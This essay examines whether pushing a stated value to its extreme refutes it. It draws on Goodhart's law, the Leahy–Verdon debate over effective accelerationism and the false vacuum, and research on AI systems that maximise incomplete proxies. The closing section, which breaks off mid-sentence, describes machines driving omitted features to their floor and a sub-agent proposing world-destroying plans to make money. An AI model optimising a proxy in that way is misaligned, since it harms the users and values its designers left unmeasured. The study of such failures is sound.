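# Goodhart's law and arguments from extremes: can pushing a stated value to its limit refute a philosophy?

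## How arguments from absurd consequences work, and what Goodhart's law says

An argument from extremes attacks a value, or a whole philosophy built on one. The critic takes the value in the words its holders use (their stated value), imagines someone pursuing it without limit, and objects to the result. People argue this way about everyday policy as much as about moral theory. Suppose a politician says that schools should raise their test scores. A critic describes a school that does nothing else. It has dropped music and sport, the teachers drill old papers all day, and the head tells weak pupils to stay at home on test days. The critic says that no parent would choose that school, so something is wrong with the politician's aim.

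The politician's supporters can answer that test scores are a proxy, a simpler stand-in for the learning that people care about, and that proxies go wrong when people pursue them hard enough. Economists call this observation Goodhart's law. If it applies to every aim that can be put into words, the critic could have described an equally bad outcome for any aim, including his own, so the outcome is no evidence against this one. Critics also argue from extremes against whole philosophies, such as total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, and effective accelerationism, a movement begun in 2022 that favours the fastest possible growth of technology and civilisation. Whether such an argument can refute a philosophy depends partly on the logic of absurd consequences and partly on how strong a claim Goodhart's law is.

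### Strict and loose reductio

Arguments from extremes are a kind of reductio ad absurdum (Latin for "reduction to absurdity"), which rejects a claim because something false, contradictory or unacceptable follows from it. In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Reductio ad Absurdum*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher sorts these arguments by whether the consequence is a self-contradiction, a falsehood, or merely an implausibility or anomaly. Only an argument that ends in self-contradiction is a reductio in the strict sense, which is what logicians and mathematicians usually mean by the term.

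Rescher's example of the strict kind is division by zero. Suppose that dividing some nonzero number x by zero gave a definite quantity Q. Then x would equal 0 times Q, which is 0, but we started with an x that is not 0. The supposition must therefore be false. The argument doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the result, and its only other premises are facts of arithmetic that nobody in the discussion wants to give up.

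A school that drills for tests all day is a bad school, but there is nothing contradictory about it. An entry in a French dictionary of argumentation, CNRS's *Absurd*, lists a "reduction to the undesirable" among the looser forms of reductio, and allows for the rejection of proposals as well as assertions. A terrible consequence is a reason to reject a proposal about what to aim at, though it doesn't count against an assertion of fact, since bad news can be true. So a loose reductio is not a fallacy when its target is a value. Rescher counts Kant's case against lying as a relative of reductio, because lying would destroy verbal communication if everyone did it. Kant imagines everyone adopting a practice, while the critic of the school imagines a single aim being pursued further and further.

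But the loose form proves less than the strict one. Written out, the critic's argument has three parts:

1. A school should raise its test scores as far as it can.
2. A school that did so would drop everything the tests do not cover.
3. No school should drop everything the tests do not cover.

Logic shows that these cannot all be true, but not which to give up. Rescher makes the same point with a chain of implications. If A implies B, B implies C, C implies D, and D is false, then A is untenable, but only "in the context of this family of givens". Someone surer of A than of the rest can reject one of the implications or accept D.

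A logic handout from De Anza College gives an example in which Joe says that everything McDonald's makes is delicious, then admits that he doesn't find its fish sandwich delicious. Jim concludes that Joe's general claim is false. Joe could also have restored consistency by deciding that he had been unfair to the sandwich, but Jim's conclusion looks more sensible because a person's opinion of one sandwich is usually firmer than their opinion of a whole menu. In ethics, people disagree about which judgment is firmer. Some trust their reaction to a particular case and let it overturn principles, while others trust a well-argued principle and suspect that their reaction to a bizarre imaginary case is mistaken. Much of the disagreement over arguments from extremes comes from this difference in confidence.

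### Three replies, and what they cost

A defender can deny that the consequence follows. Perhaps pupils who do nothing but drill get bored and tired and score worse than pupils who also read novels and play football, in which case a school that really maximised its scores would look fairly normal. This reply is often good, but it depends on the facts, and it would fail if drilling all day did produce the highest scores.

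He can also bite the bullet, which means accepting the consequence his opponent calls absurd. He may say that the drilling school is an improvement for children who would otherwise leave school unable to read, and that the critic's horror is the squeamishness of people whose own children were never at risk. Logic can't move someone who sincerely takes this position, but he loses the audience that shares the critic's reaction.

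The politician can instead say that he stated the value too simply. He wanted higher scores as a sign of learning, or higher scores with other things held equal. He can fairly complain that the critic added the words "as far as it can". "Schools should raise test scores" is a remark about which direction to move in from where schools are now, while premise 1 is the claim that they should never stop raising them. An argument from extremes always needs a premise about where to stop, and it is worth checking in each case who supplied it. A total utilitarian cannot make the politician's complaint, because "the greatest sum" is part of the doctrine and any limit on it would change the doctrine.

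One of Rescher's examples shows what happens when the reply succeeds. A man dies and leaves a town house, $30,000 in the bank, a share in the family business and several pieces of costume jewellery. His will gives his sister any three of the valuables and his daughter the rest. The sister picks the house, a bracelet and a necklace, the executor refuses, and she sues. Rescher imagines the judge answering that, on the sister's reading, she could just as well have taken the house, the bank account and the business and effectively disinherited the daughter, which the man clearly did not want. This argument from extremes is convincing, but the judge concludes only that the will expressed the man's wish badly. The argument counts against the rule as written without discrediting the value behind it.

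A politician can abuse this by answering every objection with "yes, but within reason", which leaves critics no claim to test. If his first wording was wrong, he should give a better one, and critics may push that to its limit too.

How natural the reply is also depends on why someone holds the value. People hold an instrumental value because it leads to something else, and a terminal value for its own sake. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes an agent that wants to save the world and may spend much of its time making money to do so. If it sets up a sub-agent that is only trying to make money, the sub-agent might suggest plans that destroy the world in order to make more. To the original agent, such a plan is a mistake, because it wanted the money for saving the world. An extreme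 built on an instrumental value therefore shows that the pursuer has lost sight of the purpose, and the purpose needs no revision. An extreme built on a terminal value challenges the value itself, because there is no further purpose to limit it. People who say they stand for growth, freedom or knowledge seldom say which kind of value they mean, and many have probably never had to decide.

### From monetary targets to examinations

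Charles Goodhart, a British economist who was an adviser at the Bank of England, describes the law's origin in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation indirectly, by setting targets for the quantity of money. Each country picked the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes (incomes before any correction for rising prices), and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 would account for some of that, but Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

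At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". One reason this happened with money is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets, an explanation that McIntyre's (2000) Cambridge web page about the law takes from a popular reference book. When a central bank tries to control one kind of money, business can move to a kind that the bank doesn't count. Goodhart adds that authorities who have set a target want to show that they met it, and may do nothing when they notice someone manipulating the figures.

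Goodhart writes that the sentence was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis, and that other people made it a serious part of social science. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the spread of auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar wording the year before. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, point out that her subject in that passage was examination performance. The more everyone expects students to get a good degree, the less a good degree distinguishes one student from another. Before Strathern and Hoskin, the psychologist Donald Campbell had proposed his own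 law about the corruption of social indicators, which he applied to school achievement tests in 1976. The school in the opening example is therefore one of the oldest illustrations of the idea.

All of these statements are about information. In Goodhart's version, a regularity collapses, so the central bank can no longer infer inflation from the money supply. In Strathern's, a measure stops being a good measure. Neither of them wrote that pursuing the target leads to ruin, let alone that it always does. Someone who uses Goodhart's law to explain why *any* value would produce a horror if pursued far enough is making a much bigger claim, and needs to say what would cause the horror.

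### Four ways for a measure and a goal to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which expands Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives a careful account of what can go wrong. It describes a regulator who has a true goal, G, but knows too little to act on it directly, and so acts on a proxy measure, M. For instance, the regulator might allow only states of the world in which M is above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between M and G. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

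In the adversarial kind, someone with different goals does the damage. In the usual example, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Real institutions face this problem constantly. It is less relevant to arguments from extremes, which normally suppose that a single sincere agent gets everything it asks for and nobody tries to cheat it.

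The causal kind can happen without anyone cheating. The regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal, because the measure was only a symptom of the goal or was connected to it in some other indirect way. A teaching text from Lancaster University gives the hypothetical example of policy-makers who try to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings. Couples still marry, and they don't need to be married to have children. A teacher who alters marks to raise his pupils' average makes the same sort of intervention, because he changes the measure without changing how much they have learned.

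Regressional failure happens whenever someone picks the cases that score highest on an imperfect measure. *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses height as a measure of basketball ability. Height helps, but the best player in the example is only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Choosing the tallest man means choosing partly for ability and partly for everything else that makes men tall.

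The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let the measure be the goal plus noise, M = G + N, where G and N are independent and both follow the same bell-shaped (normal) distribution, with mean 0 and equal variance. Someone scores 4. How much of the 4 is G? The two parts add up to 4, and nothing about them tells them apart, so the best prediction is 2 for each. More generally, the predicted goal is the measured score multiplied by

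variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of N),

which is one half when the variances are equal. If the noise had three times the variance of the goal, the fraction would be one quarter, and a score of 4 would predict a goal value of 1. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect cannot be avoided, because every inexact measure has some noise in it.

Regressional failure is also fairly harmless. A score of 4 predicts a goal of 2, and a score of 8 predicts a goal of 4. The gap between measure and goal grows from 2 to 4, so anyone who took the score at face value is more disappointed, but the regulator still gets more of what it wanted. (Noise with other distributions can behave worse.) If Goodhart's law involved only regressional failure, pushing a stated value to its limit would achieve less than people hoped, but it wouldn't produce a catastrophe like the critic's nightmare school.

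Catastrophe is more likely to come from extremal failure. When a proxy takes an extreme value, conditions may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed its connection to the goal. Among ordinary men, for example, taller ones tend to be better at basketball. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and had little feeling in his feet. At that extreme, height has a different cause and no longer goes with being better at basketball.

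Manheim and Garrabrant split this mechanism into two types. In the first, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes abruptly beyond a certain point. In the second, the relationship was always more complicated than the regulator's model, but the complications were too small to notice in the range where people had looked. An invented example shows how the second type differs from noise. Suppose the true relationship between the goal G and the measure M is G = M − M²/10. As long as M stays between 0 and 1, the second term subtracts at most a tenth of M, and anyone with slightly rough data would conclude that the goal equals the measure. Here is what happens as the regulator keeps pushing M higher, with the noisy measure from above for comparison.

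| Measured score | Goal predicted with equal noise | Goal when G = M − M²/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | −20 |

At low scores, the measure in the right-hand column tracks the goal more closely than the other measure does. But the goal peaks at a score of 5, returns to zero at 10, and is far below zero at 20. No amount of checking between 0 and 1 with rough data would have revealed this decline. People have this pattern in mind when they say that a good aim becomes monstrous at the extreme.

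This isn't guaranteed, though. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, the extreme worlds *may* be very different from the ordinary ones, and with a different formula the right-hand column could have levelled off or kept climbing. A critic or defender who cites Goodhart's law still has to show whether the value in question behaves like the school, like height, or like neither.

Goodhart's law is also hard to apply to philosophy because all four mechanisms need a measure and a separate goal, and somebody has to be able to tell them apart. The central bankers of 1975 could look at inflation itself and see that the money supply no longer tracked it. A school with suspiciously good results can set its pupils an unfamiliar test. But when a total utilitarian says that the sum of well-being matters for its own sake, he is stating the goal itself. If he is right about his own values, the measure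 and the goal are the same thing and can't diverge, so he can't defend his view by appealing to Goodhart's law. He has to dispute the consequence or accept it. He can avoid that choice only by saying that "the sum of well-being" was a rough description of something else he cares about. The critic will then ask what that is, and neither of them can check the answer by measuring it, as the bankers could with inflation.

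## The 2024 debate between Connor Leahy and the founder of effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. In February 2024 he debated Connor Leahy for nearly three hours about how fast civilisation should develop technology, in ML Street Talk's podcast episode *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). Leahy co-founded the AI research group EleutherAI and, according to the podcast Modern CTO, ran the AI safety company Conjecture until 2026. He thinks civilisation cannot yet handle very powerful technology, and that AI is the most urgent example. About an hour and a half into the debate, he asked whether e/acc ought to want an event that would destroy the Earth and everything near it. Some viewers thought the question exposed what Verdon was committed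 to, while others thought it was an unfair trick that would work against anybody.

### The aims of effective accelerationism

The movement's main early statement of principles is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon wrote with a co-founder who posts as Bayeslord. It begins with physics. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. A charged battery has plenty, but if its energy spreads through a room as slight warmth, almost none of it can still do work. Living things take in free energy as food or sunlight and give off heat, which raises entropy (roughly, a measure of how far energy and matter have spread out). Verdon borrows the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter supplied with outside energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and use up more of it. He concludes that the universe "exponentially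 favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. In his account, this process produced life, then intelligence, then companies and markets, which compete for resources much as organisms do.

Up to this point Verdon is describing what happens. Later in the notes he turns to aims, writing that e/acc wants to follow the "will of the universe". He means that people should embrace the physical tendency towards larger and smarter civilisations, which find more free energy and convert it "to utility at grander and grander scales". In practice this means free markets, many competing experiments and very little regulation of AI. He also writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it would not object to a future whose inhabitants ran on silicon. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks that intelligence will have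 to leave biology behind to spread to the stars.

He measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much power they use. In a December 2023 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he explains that a Type I civilisation would use as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight, a Type II civilisation the whole output of the Sun, and a Type III civilisation that of a galaxy. He also sums up the philosophy in one sentence, saying that the process that got us here "is good and we should keep it going". He says everything else in e/acc is about how to do that.

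### The question about the false vacuum

Physicists think of empty space as the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill it. But it may be only the lowest state nearby, like a ball resting in a dip halfway up a hillside. Physicists call such a state a false vacuum. If a small region of space dropped into the lower state, it would form a bubble that expanded at nearly the speed of light, so nobody on Earth would see it coming. Inside the bubble, the particles and forces that atoms depend on would be different. Nobody knows whether our vacuum is false or how to trigger a collapse, but a thought experiment can suppose that someone has built a machine to do it.

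Leahy used the idea twice. About half an hour into the debate, he asked what people should do if someone found a way to collapse the vacuum. He was testing whether Verdon would ever ban a technology, and wanted an example so dangerous that a single use could end everything. Verdon raised the opposite worry, about dangerous aliens, but after a long exchange he accepted that society might have to ban some technologies.

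The disputed exchange came about an hour later, when the two had moved on to morality. Leahy said that e/acc was apparently not about maximising entropy, and Verdon answered that it was about maximising free energy. Leahy asked whether e/acc should therefore want to collapse the false vacuum.

He put this as a question and didn't spell out an argument, but the argument behind it seems to be this:

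1. The best future is the one in which the most free energy gets released and dissipated.
2. Collapsing the false vacuum would release and dissipate more free energy than anything else anyone could do.
3. So the best thing anyone could do is collapse the false vacuum.
4. Collapsing the false vacuum would kill everyone, so it can't be the best thing to do.
5. So premise 1 is false.

The reasoning is valid, and Verdon has never suggested that he would reject step 4. That leaves the two premises at the top.

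Premise 1 doesn't match the words Verdon used. Taken literally, "maximising free energy" means keeping as much of it as possible, which would be an argument for leaving oil in the ground and stars unlit. Thermodynamics goes the other way, since everything that happens uses free energy up. Viewers on both sides noticed this. One of them suggested that Verdon had spoken loosely and that, to be consistent with his writings, he should have said that e/acc wants to maximise the *rate at which free energy is dissipated*. Leahy's question makes sense on that reading. But there is another possible reading, on which only the energy that a civilisation captures for its own use counts, and the choice makes all the difference:

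| Quantity to maximise | Effect of collapsing the vacuum |
|---|---|
| Free energy that nobody has used up | It falls |
| Free energy dissipated by any process at all | It probably rises enormously |
| Free energy that a civilisation captures and uses to sustain itself and grow | It falls to zero |

Leahy gets his conclusion only from the middle row, where premise 2 is plausible but not certain. The volume of the bubble grows with the cube of its radius, and the wall moves at nearly the speed of light, so a civilisation with slower spaceships could never release as much energy. But in the simplest models almost all of the released energy goes into pushing the wall outwards, and it is unclear how much would ever turn into heat. Premise 2 is plainly false on the bottom row because, as one viewer pointed out, free energy is energy available for work, and nobody would be left to use the energy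 of a collapsing vacuum.

Verdon says the universe favours converting free energy into entropy, but he describes e/acc's aim in terms of civilisation and utility. Premise 1 of Leahy's argument treats entropy production as Verdon's aim. This step is justified only if Verdon's aim follows from his physics alone.

### What the Crooks theorem supports

One viewer who thought that Leahy had debated badly still defended this question. When people say that they value something, we normally assume that they value other things too and would make exceptions in extreme cases. But Verdon claims the authority of an equation, which contains no such exceptions. It is exponential in the entropy produced, with nothing subtracted for outcomes that people would hate. If Verdon wants that authority, the viewer argued, he has to accept whatever the equation favours, including the destruction of everything if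 that would dissipate enough energy.

The equation is the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It applies to systems in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature while something drives them. Think of a machine that pulls a folded molecule open, then of the same machine going through its motions in reverse so that the molecule can fold again. The theorem compares the two:

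probability of producing entropy σ in the forward process ÷ probability of producing −σ in the reverse process = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy in units of Boltzmann's constant, which is very small by everyday standards. When σ is 1, the ratio is about 2.7, so a single molecule will quite often do something that looks like a film running backwards. When σ is 10, the ratio is about 22,000, and when σ is 100, it has 44 digits. A breaking egg produces far more entropy than that, which is why nobody has seen an egg put itself back together.

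So the theorem is about how hard it is to undo things. It compares a process with its own reversal, whereas Verdon needs a comparison between two different futures. It's possible to get one, but something else comes in along the way. Suppose that a system starts in state A and may end up in B or C, and suppose for simplicity that each change always produces the same amount of entropy. Applying the theorem to both changes and dividing one result by the other gives

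P(A→B) ÷ P(A→C) = [P(B→A) ÷ P(C→A)] × e^(σ_B − σ_C)

where the probabilities in square brackets are for getting back to A when the driving runs in reverse. Suppose that going to B produces 10 more units of entropy than going to C. The last factor then favours B by about 22,000 to 1. But if it is also 22,000 times harder to get back from B than from C, the bracket cancels the whole advantage and the two futures are equally likely.

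Systems often stay as they are even when a change would produce far more entropy. A stick of dynamite may lie on a shelf for years without exploding, because its molecules need a jolt before they can react. A false vacuum that lasted for billions of years would be another example. Verdon's statement that the universe exponentially favours futures with more dissipation is therefore too strong, and the viewer who held him to the word "exponentially" was accepting his mistake.

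The viewer's point remains, though, because the formula's second factor measures only how easily the system can return to where it started, not whether anyone is alive. If Verdon got his values only from physics, he would have no grounds for making an exception for human survival.

But he can't have got them from physics alone. Even a perfect theorem about which futures are likely wouldn't establish which ones to want. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". A reader commenting under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman for cancer, on the grounds that the universe wills her death and the nutrients in her body will feed younger organisms. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but he hasn't given a reason to let her die.

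Verdon does supply the missing premise when he says that the process is good and we should keep it going. This is a value judgment, and he didn't have to make it unlimited. He could have said that the process is good for as long as it supports a civilisation, and the vacuum question would have been easy to answer. The argument that physics makes no exceptions works against someone who claims that the equations tell him what to value, but not against someone who admires the process for his own reasons.

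Verdon seems to treat thermodynamics sometimes as a goal and sometimes as a description of what will happen anyway. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he called free energy a "loss function", the machine-learning term for a number that a system is trained to minimise. When Fridman asked whether people should be wary of reducing civilisation to one equation, Verdon replied that it was "just a statistical statement about the future" and compared thermodynamics with gravity, which nobody can choose to disobey. But someone has to choose a loss function, and a physical law doesn't need a movement to support it.

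The same confusion came up in a smaller way when Leahy said that he valued friendship and Verdon suggested that he did so only because evolution had built it into people. Leahy accused him of mixing up "is" and "ought", and viewers disagreed about whether he had. Explaining where a value came from is fine unless the explanation is supposed to show that friendship matters less than growth, and Verdon seems to have meant something like that. If so, his argument is weak, because evolution can explain his enthusiasm for growth just as easily.

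### The charge that the question would work against anyone

The most interesting complaint against Leahy came from a viewer who belonged to neither camp but was closer to e/acc in practical terms. The viewer said that Leahy gets his opponent to state a terminal goal, then takes the stated goal to its extreme and points at the result. According to the viewer, the result is of course terrible, because of Goodhart's law, and since the method can dismiss any philosophy, it can't be used to dismiss a specific one.

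The viewer supported this with two parodies that applied Leahy's method to his own values. In the first, Leahy had said that he liked puppies, happiness and friendship, so he must want everyone to starve, since people who cuddle puppies all day have no time to grow food. In the second, Leahy wants AI progress to stop, and human extinction would stop it, so he must want human extinction.

Another viewer, who agreed with almost everything Leahy had said, replied to the second parody that stopping AI is an instrumental goal. Leahy wants to stop it because he thinks it may kill everyone, so a way of stopping it that kills everyone would defeat his purpose. Many people who want a halt want it to be temporary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose warnings about dangerous technologies influenced this side of the argument, has said that it would be a tragedy never to build advanced AI. But Verdon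 had presented growth as what makes a future good, so he couldn't object that the extreme case failed to serve some further purpose.

This reply correctly answers the extinction parody, but it doesn't answer the puppies example. Leahy said he values happiness and friendship for their own sake, so he needs a different answer there. I think his list gives him one, because he named several things and never claimed that any one of them measures how good the world is. If everyone starves in a heap of puppies, he can object that most of what he cares about is gone.

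Someone with a single measure of goodness can't object in that way, because they have no other value to appeal to. The method is therefore most damaging to philosophies that rank all futures by one quantity and set no limit on it.

Leahy's defenders also argued that he expects a badly designed superintelligent machine to push its goal to the limit, so for him the extreme case is a forecast. The critic answered that Leahy should then have argued for the forecast, with such a machine as the subject, and left Verdon's personal values out of it. That seems fair as a complaint about the debate, but the notes make the forecast and Verdon's values harder to separate than the critic allowed. Verdon writes there that e/acc means having faith in the process of adaptation and trying to hasten "its asymptotic limit". Unlike the politician in the earlier example, whose critic added the words "as far as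 it can", Verdon wrote the equivalent words himself, and his policy is to let the process run with as little control as possible.

Leahy later explained his approach. He likes to ask questions of the form "if X were true, would you accept Y?", and he complained that people hear this as a claim that X is true. His example was whether someone who believed that human-level AI was dangerous would agree that nobody should publish it for anyone to use. Arguing about the danger is only worthwhile if the other person says yes, because otherwise it wouldn't change their mind about publishing.

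This is a good reason to ask Verdon about the vacuum. If he had said yes, he would have accepted the extreme conclusion, and if not, Leahy could have asked what else he valued, and they might have reached the real disagreement much sooner. But this only justifies asking the question. Concluding that e/acc really is committed to destroying the universe requires premise 1, which a conditional question can't establish.

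### Whether growth was Verdon's only terminal value

The evidence is mixed. In his one-sentence version of e/acc, Verdon names a single process and calls it good. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he said that intelligence, knowledge and the capture of free energy all "pop out" of one metric of progress. He also agreed when the host, the physicist Steve Hsu, suggested that e/acc's measure of our civilisation would be the one visiting aliens might use, how much of the Sun's energy it had harnessed, and that this was a very different goal from human happiness.

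But he briefly acknowledged during the debate with Leahy that growth and free energy were not his only terminal values. He had also accepted that society might need to ban some technologies, although this is weaker evidence that he had other values, since someone who cared only about growth would ban anything that threatened it. An earlier e/acc post, which Fridman read to him, lists human flourishing as a goal alongside energy, artificial general intelligence and space travel.

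His reactions are better evidence of what he values than his lists are. On Manifold he said that suffering is not objective from the standpoint of physics. In the same conversation he warned that heavy control of AI would cause a lot of suffering and oppression, and said he would rather die than live to see a totalitarian world government run by a single AI. Someone who only wanted to maximise energy capture would judge that government by how much energy it would capture.

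It is also unclear how literally he meant the slogans. He told Fridman that as Beff Jezos he pushed his own thoughts a bit further than he otherwise would. In 2026 he added that he had deliberately taken the opposite of the prevailing position, because social media rewarded extremes and he wanted to shift the balance of opinion.

So Verdon probably doesn't hold growth as his only terminal value, and Leahy's question is a poor guide to what Verdon would do with a vacuum-collapsing machine. It works better as an objection to the doctrine Verdon published. Like the dead man's will in Rescher's example, the doctrine is worded in a way that allows something its author almost certainly didn't want, and Verdon should revise it.

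By 2026 Verdon had something closer to a measure. He spoke about maximising the persistence of civilisation, and about the energy it captures "towards sustenance and growth". Vacuum collapse is no objection to this measure, because it would end civilisation. A different extreme does raise an objection. By this measure, a civilisation of machines with no humans left would rank above any society with humans in it if it captured ten times as much energy and lasted longer.

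Hsu put a version of this to Verdon, on behalf of people who feel that nothing could make up for the disappearance of humanity. Verdon answered that evolution had given them this attachment, that every lineage is competing to persist, and that they should try to look at the competition from outside. He expects some humans to edit their genes, some to merge with machines, and some machines to have no tie to humans at all, and he said he was at peace with all of it. This comes close to accepting the extreme conclusion. He softens it by predicting that people who embrace technology will keep a place in the future, but that prediction doesn't put a limit on the value itself.

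In the notes, the founder also tries to answer the worst form of the objection, in which the machines that replace us are not conscious. He writes that such "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, so nobody needs to worry about them. That would be a good reply if it were true, but he offers no evidence for it. Leahy would have had a much stronger argument if he had asked about a future of unconscious machines instead of the vacuum.

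### Verdon's own arguments from extremes

Verdon also argues from extremes when he criticizes the pursuit of safety. He told Fridman that no amount of central control would ever be enough to guarantee safety. Even if people were 99.9999% safe, he argued, someone could always ask for another nine, which would eventually lead to total surveillance. His argument has the weakness that his own defenders complained about, because hardly anyone who asks for safer AI wants safety above everything else.

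The founder of effective accelerationism makes a more ambitious argument against effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and take the actions that do the most good. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said its loss function counts "hedons", or units of pleasure, and treats suffering as negative. In 2026 he admitted that he didn't know whether all effective altruists think this way. He said the function has "spurious minima", so a person who follows it may end up worrying about the pain of farmed shrimp, stimulating their own brain, or scrolling through TikTok forever. He argued that they would feel good for a while, but that the long-run result is "decay and death".

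In machine learning, a spurious minimum is a place where a system gets stuck because the result looks better than anything nearby, although a better one exists elsewhere by the same measure. Endless scrolling fits this description if it leads to decay and death, because a dead person feels no pleasure. A hedonist who adds up pleasure over the whole future would then reject it too, so Verdon's objection would apply only to short-sighted hedonism. If the scrolling could go on happily forever, it would not be spurious for a hedonist, and Verdon would be saying that pleasure isn't the only thing that matters. He may well be right, but that is an ordinary disagreement about values, and calling the result "spurious" makes it sound like a technical fault.

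On Manifold he gave a deeper reason for distrusting pleasure. He thinks pleasure and pain are a "biased and noisy estimator" of how likely we are to persist. Pain signals danger, for example, and the pain of a break-up signals that we have become less likely to pass on our genes. He therefore treats pleasure as a proxy for persistence, and asks why we should follow it when we could aim at persistence directly. But his biology could show at most that evolution "used" pleasure to keep our ancestors alive, and it doesn't follow that we value pleasure for that reason. People who use contraception don't usually think it's a mistake to enjoy sex that won't produce children.

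His alternative is physical energy, which he told Fridman is an objective quantity that "cannot be gamed". He contrasted it with GDP, which depends on a currency whose value changes. He is right that a joule is the same everywhere and that nobody can create one by changing the accounts. But people can also game a measure by really increasing it without producing the benefit that made it worth increasing. Suppose a country covers a desert with solar panels and uses the electricity to run heaters in the open air. The country really would use more energy and move up the Kardashev scale, but nobody would be better off.

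Verdon could answer that he counts only energy that a civilisation uses to sustain itself, to grow or to produce utility. That would rule out the heaters, but it would also give up the advantage he claimed for energy, because no instrument can measure how much of a country's power went into something useful. Somebody has to decide that, and people who disagree about what is worth having will decide differently.

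Verdon's own work provides a simpler counterexample. He founded a company, Extropic, to build computers that need far less energy, and in 2026 he spoke of getting 10,000 times more intelligence from each watt. He said that a civilisation's total intelligence is its power multiplied by its intelligence per watt, and called that total "the ultimate good". A civilisation that uses 10 trillion watts and gets one unit of intelligence from each has 10 trillion units. One that uses 1 trillion watts and gets 10,000 units from each has 10,000 trillion. The second uses a tenth of the energy but is a thousand times better by the standard Verdon now calls ultimate. For him, then, energy is a proxy for intelligence, which has no unit as clear as the joule.

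## Machines that maximise a stated objective

Leahy's critic assumed that every stated value leads to something terrible if anyone pursues it far enough. AI researchers have a practical reason to find out whether that is true. Many AI systems learn by raising a score that their designers chose, and the designers often leave out of it things they care about, because they forgot them or couldn't measure them. A person given an instruction fills in most of these gaps without thinking, but a program that only raises its score can't. Researchers have worked out some of the conditions under which this does harm, and have seen it happen in experiments.

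### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. People want more of every feature, but all of them draw on limited resources, so beyond a certain point more of one means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum value. A machine receives a proxy that depends on only some of the features, and keeps changing the world to raise that proxy for as long as it can.

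They prove that if this process settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its floor. If a missing feature were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not yet have settled. The proof requires only that the machine be indifferent to the missing features, not hostile to them.

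Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the site's true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero and that the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The designers tell the machine to maximise revenue plus engagement. If it shifts resources evenly, the site passes through a state with 5 units of each and the best possible total, 20. But revenue plus engagement is then only 10, and the machine can raise it to about 14.1 by cutting diversity and well-being to zero. The total is then also about 14.1, less than the 16 the site started with.

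A longer list would have helped. If the designers had also included diversity, the machine would have ended with about 5.8 units of each of three features, a total of 17.3. That is better than the starting point, although well-being still falls to zero. So the critic was partly right about Leahy, because a machine that maximised only puppies, happiness and friendship would still sacrifice whatever he had forgotten to mention.

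### When the omission does harm

Pushing a feature to its minimum can be harmless. *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives a simple example. Two features, x and y, share a budget of 5 units, and a unit of y is always worth twice as much as a unit of x. The proxy counts only y, so a machine that maximises it spends the whole budget on y and leaves x at zero. This is the best possible use of the budget, even though the proxy omits x, which also has value. The example refutes the claim that every incomplete statement of a value fails at the extreme.

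Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem doesn't guarantee that the final state is bad, so they looked for a condition that would, and chose a mathematical property called compactness. Roughly, it means that for any level of value you name, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. They prove that when this holds, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true value below any level you choose, as long as one of the features the proxy omits can fall low enough.

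Neth has two objections to this condition. First, the floor may not be low enough, in which case we can't conclude from the theorem that anything gets worse. Second, compactness rules out any scale of value with a worst possible score. Suppose we squeezed the values of all states onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing their ranking. The machine would do exactly the same things and harm the same victims, but the condition would no longer hold. A good account of the harm shouldn't depend on how we number the scale.

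An example shows how much the floor matters. Let x stand for happiness and y for beauty, and let true value be x + y. The possible states are those in which

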